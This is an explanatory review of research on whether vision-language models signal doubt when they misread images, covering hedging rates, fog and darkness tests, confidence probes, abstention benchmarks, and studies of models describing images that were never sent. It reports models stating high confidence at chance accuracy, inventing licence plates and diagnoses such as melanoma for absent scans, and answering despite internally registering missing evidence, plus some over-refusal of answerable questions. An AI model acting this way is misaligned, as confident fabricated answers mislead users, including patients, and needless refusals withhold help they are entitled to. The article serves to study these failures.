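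|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

Asking the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same question again would rarely have helped. It answered 97.5% of the questions correctly in all four tries and only 97.9% in at least one.

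### Mostly errors of sight

The 18 models failed 5,823 of 58,752 attempts. About 95% of these failures were wrong answers, and the rest were mainly safety refusals and answers that ran out of space. To find the causes, Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 read one wrong answer from each model to each question that model had failed, 1,492 answers in all. They assumed that a model's other wrong answers to the same question had the same cause.

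By this count, 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving the image. The two largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounts (23%). In 16% of the failed pairs, the error involved an object partly hidden or overlapped by others, such as keys bunched on a ring.

The answer was off by one or had a single wrong element in 40% of the failed pairs and in 173 of the 303 counting errors. Expressions of doubt would help users most with these small errors, since a count of 13 looks as plausible as a count of 14.

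More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Kelly and colleagues compared low reasoning effort with the highest effort they tested. Averaged over the 18 models, the share of groups with all 16 answers right rose by about 23 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only about 4 points on vision questions. The gain was 1.9 points for counting objects and 2.0 for interpreting arrows and pointers.

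Individual models differed widely from the average. With more reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each gained about 20 points on vision, while eight of the 18 models scored lower. Gemini 4 Hydrogen had the largest drop, from 62.1% to 47.9%. The exam has only 51 groups of vision questions, so most of these drops could be due to chance.

### How often the wrong answers showed doubt

The same judge also noted whether each wrong answer expressed doubt or offered alternatives. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, then repeated the labelling.

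| Models from | Failed cases with a hedge, first judge | Failed cases with a hedge, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 39% | 26% |
| Google | 14% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 7% | 6% |
| All three | 19% | 13% |

Only 4% of wrong responses gave no definite answer. Every question on the exam has an answer, so declining counted as wrong. This figure covers all failures, including the quarter or so that were unrelated to vision.

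The judges agreed on the cause of the error in 84% of cases but differed a lot on how often Anthropic's models hedged. People only spot-checked the first judge's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, though the ranking looks more reliable. Both judges were among the tested models and could have favoured their own developer's models, but a Google model also found the most hedging in Anthropic's answers, so that bias can't explain the ranking.

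The ranking still isn't a fair comparison, because each model failed a different set of questions. GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers in 2.2% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 7.1%, and the few questions that Astra failed may be ones where nothing in the picture gives a reason for doubt. Some questions also left little room to hedge, such as one in the coloured-letters group that required the model to list only the colours.

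### Why the right answers matter

Anthropic's 39%, which looks like the best result in the table, could come from a model whose hedging is useful, useless or misleading. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 100 wrong and hedges on 39 of those. Whether the hedges are useful depends on how often it also hedges on the 900 right answers.

| Right answers with a hedge | All answers with a hedge | Wrong among hedged answers | Wrong among unhedged answers |
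|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (5%) | 84 | 46% | 7% |
| 351 (39%) | 390 | 10% | 10% |
| 540 (60%) | 579 | 7% | 14% |

If the model hedges on only 5% of its right answers, a hedged answer is about seven times as likely to be wrong as an unhedged one, so a user should check it. If the model hedges on 39% of its right answers, a hedge is uninformative. If it hedges on 60%, hedged answers are less likely to be wrong than unhedged ones, and a user would do better to check the unhedged ones first.

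OpenAI's low figure is equally open to interpretation. If a model hedged on 7 of its 100 wrong answers and on only one right answer, hedging would be a strong sign of error, since seven of the eight hedged answers would be wrong. But the model would still give the other 93 wrong answers without hedging.

Kelly and colleagues labelled only wrong answers, so we don't know which of these cases applies to which model. Labelling a sample of their nearly 53,000 right answers would settle the question.

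A model can express doubt whether or not a question has an answer. *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 1,500 questions without a true answer, such as what a mechanical horse in a picture consumes to keep running. The models could answer "5" to indicate that the answer was unknown. When the question came without a list of possible answers, LLaVA-7B, a small open model, did so 96.7% of the time, more than any of the others. Judged on these questions alone, it would seem the most cautious of the four, but it also answered "5" to 97.2% of 1,000 ordinary questions that had answers.

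### A scene that fades into fog

In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) tested whether models express more doubt as the visual evidence gets worse, which a test with a fixed set of pictures can't show. They added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs in measured steps, drew a red box around one object in each, and asked models to identify it from four possible answers.

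The fog follows a standard physical formula. Each point in the new picture mixes the scene's own brightness J with the brightness B of the fog:

new brightness = J × t + B × (1 − t), where t = e^(−3.912 × distance / visibility)

The quantity t is the share of the scene's own light that reaches the camera. If an object's distance equals the visibility, t is 2%. The typical scene in these photographs was about 14 metres away, so about 42% of its light reaches the camera when visibility is 62.5 metres, 3% when it is 15.6 metres and 0.1% when it is 7.8 metres. A program estimated the distances from the photographs, so the figures in metres are rough.

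Fauzan and Surya tested five small open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters. They recorded each model's accuracy, its answer probability (compared only among the listed options) and its stated confidence. In two further runs they added a fifth option, worded either "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or "I don't know". These are the results for Qwen3-VL-2B:

| Visibility | Correct | Answer probability | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
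|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% | 1% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |

In the densest fog, the model's accuracy was 25%, which is chance level with four options, but it still stated 90% confidence on average. Asking it to give a low number if the image was too unclear did not help. With that instruction, its average confidence in the densest fog was 96% on a smaller sample.

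Fauzan and Surya compared the visibility at which a model's accuracy and its answer probability had each fallen halfway from their clear-weather values to chance. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy reached this point at 12.4 metres. Its answer probability still hadn't reached it at 1.95 metres, less than a sixth of that visibility. The same was true of the three other models that were confident on clear photographs. The ratio holds even if all the estimated distances are off by the same factor. Of these four models, only the largest, Qwen3-VL-4B, lowered its stated confidence much, from 95% to 61%.

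The option to decline worked much better. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so the share of questions it guesses on is roughly:

share guessed = (1 − accuracy) / 0.75

For Qwen3-VL-2B, this gives an ideal rate of 35% at 15.6 metres and 83% at 7.8 metres. The model chose "too unclear" on 44% and 85% of questions at those levels, so its overall rates were close to ideal. These totals don't show whether it declined the questions it would have got wrong.

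### The wording of the way out

Qwen3-VL-2B declined far less often in the same fog when the option to decline was worded "I don't know" instead of "too unclear". Fauzan and Surya also simulated murky water, where the model chose "I don't know" on at most 30% of questions. Gemma-4-E2B declined about equally often with either wording. A fifth model, SmolVLM2-2.2B, chose "too unclear" on 96% of questions about clear photographs, although it got 85% of them right when it had to answer.

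The type of question mattered even more. Fauzan and Surya also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is the object inside the red box a dog?", with "too unclear" as a third option. One image was plain grey except for the red box. Qwen3-VL-2B called this image too unclear 85% of the time when asked the four-answer question, but never when asked the yes-or-no question, which it answered "No". That answer is partly defensible, since the image shows no dog. But a user who asks whether there is a car ahead in the fog would get a "No" with a stated confidence of 100%.

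Common robustness tests would miss this. By Fauzan and Surya's conversion, the five fog levels in a widely used test correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres. At those distances, all five models stayed within five points of their clear-weather accuracy. However, Fauzan and Surya tested only small models and did not measure the point at which people stop recognising the objects.

Fog is also an easy case for declining because it turns the whole picture grey. A model could learn to choose "too unclear" for grey pictures regardless of how reliably it reads them. A sharp photograph of a clock has no such cue, so declining appropriately in fog is weak evidence about how models handle perceptual blind spots.

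### Declining without an invitation

Fauzan and Surya gave the model a fifth option on every question, which showed it that it could decline. Most tests of abstention, including the spatial one with furnished rooms, do the same. People asking about a photograph rarely list "I cannot tell" as a possible answer, so these tests don't measure how models behave in ordinary use.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) compares how often models decline unanswerable questions with how often they recognize them when asked. The test has 300 questions about unedited photographs, and for half of them the photograph doesn't contain enough evidence for an answer. He and Chen first gave models only the image and the question, and a separate model judged whether each reply answered or declined. They then asked the same models whether each question was answerable, yes or no. The last column of the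 table can be calculated from the two before it because the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Models and prompt | Declined, unanswerable questions | Declined, answerable questions | Declines that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, question only | 11.4% | 0.0% | about 100% |
| Eight open models, asked if answerable | 78.0% | 22.8% | 77% |
| Three closed models, question only | 16.3% | 2.0% | 89% |
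| Three closed models, asked if answerable | 94.9% | 31.6% | 75% |

The closed models recognised nearly all the unanswerable questions when asked to judge whether the photograph answered them, but declined only about one in six when simply asked to answer. They were also too cautious when asked to judge, rejecting almost a third of the questions that the photograph did answer. A model that scores well on a test with an option to decline may therefore rarely decline in ordinary use, and may refuse many answerable questions when given the option.

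Offering a model answers to choose from can also affect how often it declines. GPT-4.1 indicated that the answer was unknown for 79% of Saadat and colleagues' questions about well-known fictional and mythological figures, but for only 14% when the prompt listed four answers, all of them wrong. Both prompts explained how to decline, so the plausible wrong answers probably caused the drop. However, these questions test knowledge and logic more than visual perception, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

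Tests that let models decline to answer can also contain accidental clues to the right choice. He and Chen trained probes to look for such clues in older tests. In TUBench, which blanked out table cells to create unanswerable questions, a probe that saw only the image could spot those questions more than 99% of the time. In MM-UPD, a probe that saw only the text was right in 90% of cases. He and Chen removed questions whose wording gave the answer away. Their own labels aren't perfect, since AI models wrote and checked the questions, and a manual audit of 100 examples found 93% of the labels correct.

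He and Chen's results also provide the comparison that *Humanity's First Exam* lacks, at least for declining. When models weren't prompted to judge the question, they seldom declined, but they nearly always had good reason when they did, so such a reply is worth taking seriously. An ordinary answer is much less informative, because 46% of the questions that the closed models answered were unanswerable, compared with half of all the questions. Whether a model declines or answers may be an even less reliable sign of whether it has misread an image, because the unanswerable questions asked about evidence missing from the photograph, whereas a clock that a model misreads by three hours still shows the right time.

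## Do a model's confidence signals register errors that its answer hides?

Some confidence signals do register errors that the answer hides. In small open models, the probabilities behind an answer can separate right answers from wrong ones even when the model's stated confidence is about 90% for all of them. These probabilities are much less reliable on questions that target visual weaknesses, and there is little direct evidence about the largest models.

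### Three signals for one answer

Suppose a model reads a clock as 7:45 and expresses no doubt. Anyone can ask the model to state its confidence, but only someone with access to its output distribution can see the probability it gave that answer. With open models, researchers can also train a linear probe to predict from the internal activations whether an answer is right.

The usual way to compare such signals is AUROC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). It is the chance that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Here are two signals for five invented clock readings:

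| Reading | Result | Answer probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B | Right | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C | Wrong | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| D | Right | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| E | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Answer probability ranks A and B above both wrong answers, and D above E but below C. The right answer ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Stated confidence is tied in all six pairs, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

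AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, while calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that states the same confidence for every answer can have a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is always 0.5.

### Food photographs in bad light

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared stated confidence and answer probability on the same answers. Two small open models had to name the dish in each of 100 photographs, choosing from four options. Ferdous then degraded the photographs in six ways, such as blur, glare and darkness, at three strengths each. With the originals, this makes 19 conditions and 1,900 answers per model. (Answer probability here is the average over the answer's tokens, not their product, so long names are not at a disadvantage.)

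Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. In severe darkness, the model identified only 22% of the dishes correctly, about chance, but its average confidence was still 0.87. The table shows the five conditions with the most errors among those Ferdous highlights.

| Condition | Wrong answers per 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, answer probability |
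|---|---|---|---|
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Very low resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate darkness | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe darkness | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Answer probability was clearly the better signal in the first four conditions. In severe darkness it lost that advantage, and the 95% interval for its AUROC (0.48 to 0.75) includes chance. Mean answer probability was only 0.06 lower there than on the clean photographs, while accuracy was 0.77 lower. The AUROC on the clean photographs was 0.92, but the model made only one mistake on them, so this figure reflects only how that one wrong answer ranked against the correct ones.

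The second model, SmolVLM, gave a usable confidence number in one of 15 pilot attempts, so Ferdous measured only its answer probability. The AUROC for that probability ranged from 0.54 to 0.96, and several intervals were too wide to rule out chance.

A follow-up, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), tested larger and compressed models on 5,700 answers. Compression here means 4-bit quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. These are averages over the 19 conditions:

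| Model | Accuracy | Replies with a confidence number | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, full precision | 90.4% | 99% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, 4-bit | 88.8% | 64% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 4-bit | 93.5% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.98 |

The larger of the two 4-bit models had a much better answer probability but only a slightly better stated confidence. Compressing the 2B model lowered its accuracy by just 1.6 points but reduced the AUROC of its answer probability from 0.95 to 0.80, a drop that would not be apparent from accuracy alone. Calibration error would also be misleading. For the full-precision 2B model, it was lower for stated confidence (0.011) than for answer probability (0.053), even though answer probability was the more useful signal.

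Ferdous also set a threshold on answer probability that let each model answer on 90% of the clean photographs, then applied it to the degraded ones. In severe darkness the 7B model answered 39% of the questions and got all of them right. The 4-bit 2B model answered 48% and got 12% of those wrong.

In the follow-up, the full-precision 2B model got 60% right in severe darkness, compared with 22% in the first study. Ferdous had changed the scoring to accept a bare dish name, which may explain part of the difference. But the model's average accuracy was slightly lower than before, so something else probably changed too. The drop to 22% in the first study, and the failure of answer probability as a signal of error that went with it, may not be stable findings.

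### Harder questions

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested six open models with up to 32 billion parameters on questions that target perception. The study used AUROC to measure how well answer probability separates right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 equal to chance. AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.67 on MMVP, which uses pairs of images that a common type of encoder has trouble telling apart. It was between 0.54 and 0.85 on POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture. In six of Zhang's examples, three models all gave the wrong answer with a probability above 0.99. A threshold on answer probability high enough to catch those errors would also reject nearly every other answer.

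Zhang also blurred the part of each image that the question was about. On 83 questions where the blur hardly affected one model's output, linear probes on the models' vision encoders distinguished blurred from sharp images 72% to 79% of the time, but the most probable answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the questions. Zhang's selection of questions guarantees a small effect on that one model, but the effect on the other five was almost as small. So the encoder's output can reflect lost detail even when the answer doesn't change.

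A model can also assign nearly the same probability to all its answers, right or wrong. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 55.6% of 2,000 questions about everyday images correctly, with an average token-level confidence of 0.999. Confidence that high gives no warning of the errors, but the paper goes a little too far in concluding that the signal is useless, because tiny differences between the scores could still rank the answers usefully.

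The best direct evidence on a large closed model is about GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's answer probability with its stated confidence on multiple-choice questions about images. Answer probability had the higher AUROC on both MMBench, a general test (0.91 against 0.70), and MMStar, which is harder (0.74 against 0.59). But for four open models on the specialist questions of MMMU-Pro, stated confidence had the higher AUROC (0.58 to 0.78, against 0.32 to 0.57).

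Token probabilities can also miss an error when the model reasons before answering. *You Only Think Once* (2026) points out that when a model misreads an axis label at the start, the later steps are consistent with the misreading and therefore have high probabilities. Similarly, once a model has written that a clock's hour hand is just past 8, "8:45" would be a likely continuation, and its probability would be little evidence of where the hand is. In the paper's tests on mathematical problems with pictures, the model answered each problem eight times. Weighting these answers by token probability gained at most 0.6 points over a simple majority vote.

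### Where the stated number comes from

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, May 2025) surveyed stated confidence across commercial and open models and found that most were overconfident. The table gives the results on MMMU-Pro. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. The last column uses this sum, except for o3, which is well calibrated, so its accuracy and calibration error give only a range for its average confidence.

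| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.7% | 0.496 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 97% |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 95% |
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 69% to 78% |

The larger Qwen model had the smaller calibration error because it was right more often, even though its confidence also seems to have been higher. Only o3 stated much less confidence than the others, although it was the most accurate. Xuan and colleagues credit its training to reason with images, but had no access to the details of that training. Most models were also worse calibrated when a problem came as an image than when the same content came as text. GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.216 with images and 0.131 with text.

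Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on the reasoning before it. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B, mostly on mathematical problems with pictures. In one experiment they replaced the model's description of the image with a different one and changed nothing else. The 4B model's confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases.

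In a second experiment, they hid more and more of the reasoning from the model before it gave its confidence. Its confidence fell slightly until they had hidden three quarters of the reasoning, then rose again when they hid all of it. They also compared confidence just before and just after the model wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". In 78.5% of these cases, confidence changed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it did not consistently drop. In one case, the model wrote six such phrases, reached a wrong answer, and stated a confidence of 9 out of 10.

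Yang and colleagues then tested models trained with *VL-Calibration* (2026), a method that teaches a model to give separate confidence scores for its perception and its reasoning. Training reduced the 8B model's average calibration error from 0.402 to 0.081 and raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.77. But it also weakened the link between confidence and reasoning. Giving the 4B model a different image description now left its confidence almost unchanged in 82% to 90% of cases, and hiding all of the 8B model's reasoning raised its confidence on nine of ten benchmarks. Confidence also responded less to errors in the image description than to errors in the logic or the final answer.

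The higher AUROC means that the trained confidence score helps find wrong answers, whatever it depends on. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could achieve this by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty. Such a score could prompt a user to double-check a hard diagram, but it wouldn't flag the one clock in ten that the model misreads for no obvious reason. *VL-Calibration*'s own analysis is consistent with this, since visual details that the model misperceived or invented were the main source of its confident wrong answers.

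### What a probe can find

*You Only Think Once* trained a probe on activations from the middle layers to predict whether a model's answer was right. The AUROC was 0.72 for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, 0.82 for one with 2 billion and 0.86 for one with 4 billion. The errors included faulty mathematics as well as misread pictures, so these figures do not measure how well a probe detects misreadings alone.

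Other probes have the simpler task of detecting whether the visual evidence is there at all. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked nine open models 1,000 questions each, once with the real image and once with a black one. A probe on the activations at the last token of text could tell the two cases apart with at least 99% accuracy in every model. The models differed far more in how often they made up an answer about the black image. Qwen3-VL-32B did so 1.1% of the time, Pixtral-12B 91.0% and Molmo2-4B 99.4%.

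Hong and Quan conclude only that a failure to register the missing image cannot explain the invented answers, because the activations do register that it is missing. They caution that their probe doesn't test whether the model uses this information. A black image is also an extreme case, and a probe could detect it from brightness alone. The same study used two other measures of how strongly blanking the image affected a model's output. Both were barely better than chance at predicting whether the model's answer to the real image was right (AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.56).

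The paper has also changed a lot since it first appeared in March 2026. Earlier versions reported that in 75.9% of cases a model registered the black image, depended on it for its output and still made up an answer. Hong and Quan later found that their test had counted 4,299 explicit refusals as invented answers. The corrected figure is 28.1%, and in 47.8% of cases the model properly refused. Human readers checked a sample of 25 of the remaining invented answers and found that 20 gave no sign that the image was blank.

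Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, made the missing evidence less obvious. They built 1,404 pairs of questions about simulated scenes, such as balls falling through pegs. In one version of each pair, the video shows the outcome. In the other, a wall hides it, the video stops before an unpredictable outcome, or the video is intact but the question has no answer. Their score is

score = accuracy × (share of unanswerable questions declined − share of answerable questions declined)

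where a negative difference counts as zero. A model that always answers scores zero, and so does one that always declines.

The best of 16 models scored only 0.292 when the prompt didn't mention declining to answer. The table compares this prompt with one that told models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | Score, plain prompt | Declined when unanswerable, plain → instructed | Declined when answerable, plain → instructed |
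|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.292 | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.199 | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.142 | 28% → 39% | 1.1% → 8.9% |
| GPT-5 High | 0.064 | 10% → 57% | 0.6% → 1.4% |

Pramono and colleagues then trained probes on Qwen3-VL-8B to tell answerable from unanswerable cases. They trained each probe on one kind of case, such as hidden outcomes, and tested it on another, such as questions with a false premise. The AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 across twelve combinations. The range was similar, 0.51 to 0.88, when they restricted the unanswerable cases to those in which the model had confabulated. They picked the best layer for each combination after seeing the results, which somewhat inflates the figures. Still, a probe that had learned only to detect a wall could not have recognised a false premise.

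Pramono and colleagues also tested whether this information can affect what the model does. They took the direction in which activations shift from answerable to unanswerable cases and added it to the activations for answerable questions. With the prompt that allowed "I don't know", Qwen then declined 54% of them instead of 11%. Subtracting the direction on unanswerable questions cut refusals from 67% to 32%. But with the plain prompt, adding it raised refusals only from 0% to 1%. They conclude that the prompt acts as a gate in Qwen, controlling whether the direction affects refusals. They found only a partial gate in Gemma 4 E4B and none in LLaVA-Video-7B.

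### From small models to the largest

Stated confidence is easy to test in closed models, and how well it matches accuracy varies a lot between them. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test without images, the stated confidence of Claude Opus 4.6 closely matched its accuracy, while that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was almost unrelated to its accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested AI agents on research questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. In one condition, 123 answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5 and an accuracy of 82.9%. Across models from six labs, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more.

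Models also differ on questions that involve images. In Vohra and Xu's test of small details, Claude Sonnet 5.5 signalled doubt on nearly all the questions it got wrong for lack of detail, but the two Gemini models did so on little more than half of theirs. Qwen2-VL-2B's flat 0.87 to 0.90 is therefore a poor guide to the largest models, although some of them still state high confidence in most of their errors.

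GPT-4o's results and the improvement from 2 to 7 billion parameters suggest that answer probability still signals errors in larger models. But GPT-4o was asked to answer without long reasoning, and Ferdous compared only two sizes from one family. Current frontier models often reason at length before answering, which is when a misreading can make a wrong answer look probable.

Nobody outside the labs can run probes on closed models, but TRAPSBench offers indirect evidence. When allowed to say "I don't know", GPT-5 High declined 47 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions and only 0.8 points more of the answerable ones. It could not have been that selective without some information about which questions it could answer. The main finding, that models register missing evidence and answer anyway, therefore probably extends to large models. The TRAPSBench result is weaker evidence about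 misread images, where the picture does contain the evidence needed to answer.

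## Does a detailed description show that the model looked at the image?

A detailed description does not show that the model looked at the image, because models can write equally detailed descriptions when there is no image. The clearest evidence comes from Asadi and colleagues, who asked models about images without supplying any. It is much harder to tell whether a model relied on an image it did receive.

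### Describing an image that nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including X-rays, handwritten notes, licence plates and birds, and sent them as text, with no images attached. One was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The right reply is that there is no X-ray. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several related models through their APIs. GPT-5 then judged the replies, and any that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

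The mirages were so specific that any one of them would pass for a careful description of a real picture. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with matching textbook features. When asked to name a celestial object, GPT-4.1 described the rings of Saturn, Gemini 3 Pro the polar ice cap of Mars, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the cratered highlands of the Moon.

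The mirage rate depended heavily on the wording around the question. When the prompt told models to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Testers often add such instructions because they improve accuracy when there is an image. Mentioning an attachment ("Number of attachments: 1") also raised the rates sharply. Models produced fewer mirages in the ordinary chat interfaces, but adding the attachment line removed most of that difference. The line gives a model some reason to assume there is an attachment, so these higher rates partly measure reliance on the prompt. Still, a program that adds the line automatically could also add it when the upload has failed.

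A confident description is therefore weak evidence that an upload worked. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploads fail, and the model describes every image it receives and 60% of the missing ones. It then writes 9,960 confident descriptions, 60 of them for missing images. A confident description lowers the chance that the upload failed from 1% to 0.6%. If the model describes 95% of the missing images, the chance falls only to 0.95%.

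### Diagnoses of absent scans

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology image. They repeated each request 200 times. Each request said it had one attachment, but no image was included. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common single outcomes, but replies that named a disease outnumbered them overall. The model often diagnosed melanoma, carcinoma or a kind of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

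One possible reason is that people publish and discuss scans mostly when something is wrong with them, and someone who asks about "my skin mole" is usually worried about it. The study did not test this explanation. Its results show that a failed upload would not reliably produce a harmless default answer, but not that Gemini 3 Pro reports disease too often in real scans. Testing that would require real scans with known diagnoses.

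### High scores without images

The next experiment removed the images from six established tests of visual understanding, three of them medical. Asadi and colleagues tested four models and calculated what they call the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. The average for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical tests were at the upper end.

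Part of this is guessing. One of the tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that got 70% of them right with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%. The paper gives enough figures to correct for guessing on three multiple-choice tests, so the last column of the table subtracts the chance rate from both accuracies before dividing. Chance is 20% for the five-option questions of MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA (medicine), and 25% for the four-option questions of MMMU-Pro (university subjects).

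| Test and model | Without images | With images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
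| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

Gemini 3 Pro's figures are well below the 70% to 80% average. They also conflict with the paper's statement that, in every pairing of model and test, accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy the images added. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro got 32.1% without images and the images added 36.7 points. The figures without images come from a later step of the study, so the prompts may have differed. (Naming the test in the prompt was enough to raise Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images.)

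Even after the correction, the models kept between a quarter and two-thirds of their accuracy. This is partly because of the tests, since the wording of a question, its answer options or a leaked copy in the training data can give the answer away. A model that scores high without images may still use the images it gets. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, more than doubled with images on both medical and microscopy questions. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images, but their result means that a score on one of these tests can't be taken as a measure of how well a model sees.

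The most extreme case involved a model that cannot accept images. Asadi and colleagues took a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters and trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large test on chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions it outscored all the frontier models in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source, so the comparison does not measure skill at reading X-rays. The result shows that many of the questions can be answered from patterns in their text. It does not establish whether the frontier models used the same patterns, since nobody had trained them on this test in the same way.

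### Cleaning the tests

Asadi and colleagues dropped every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. Only 23% to 26% of the questions remained. When given the images for the remaining questions, the models scored 67% to 73% on MMMU-Pro but only 15% to 23% on MicroVQA, where guessing gives 20%. Dropping the questions changed the ranking of the three models on two of the three tests.

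Lucky guesses could account for much of the cut. If three models guess independently, at least one of them will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of five-option questions and on 58% of four-option ones, so the procedure would discard about half of a good test. The remaining questions are also a biased sample, because a question was kept only if all three models answered it wrongly or not at all without the image. In many of these questions, the text probably points towards a wrong answer. The MicroVQA result suggests that the images seldom corrected the models on such questions, but it isn't a fair estimate of how well the models read microscope images in general. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

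### Told to guess

Without images, GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three tests when it was told that they were missing than when it wasn't. Asadi and colleagues told it by adding a line to the prompt, which explained that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the added line in 23 of the 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

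The drop is odd because the questions and answer options were the same in both conditions. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two ways. When it guesses openly, it is cautious and relies on obvious clues in the question. When it proceeds as if it had an image, it also exploits patterns in the test that people can't easily spot. If they are right, test makers, who often ask models to guess in order to find questions that don't need an image, would miss some of those questions.

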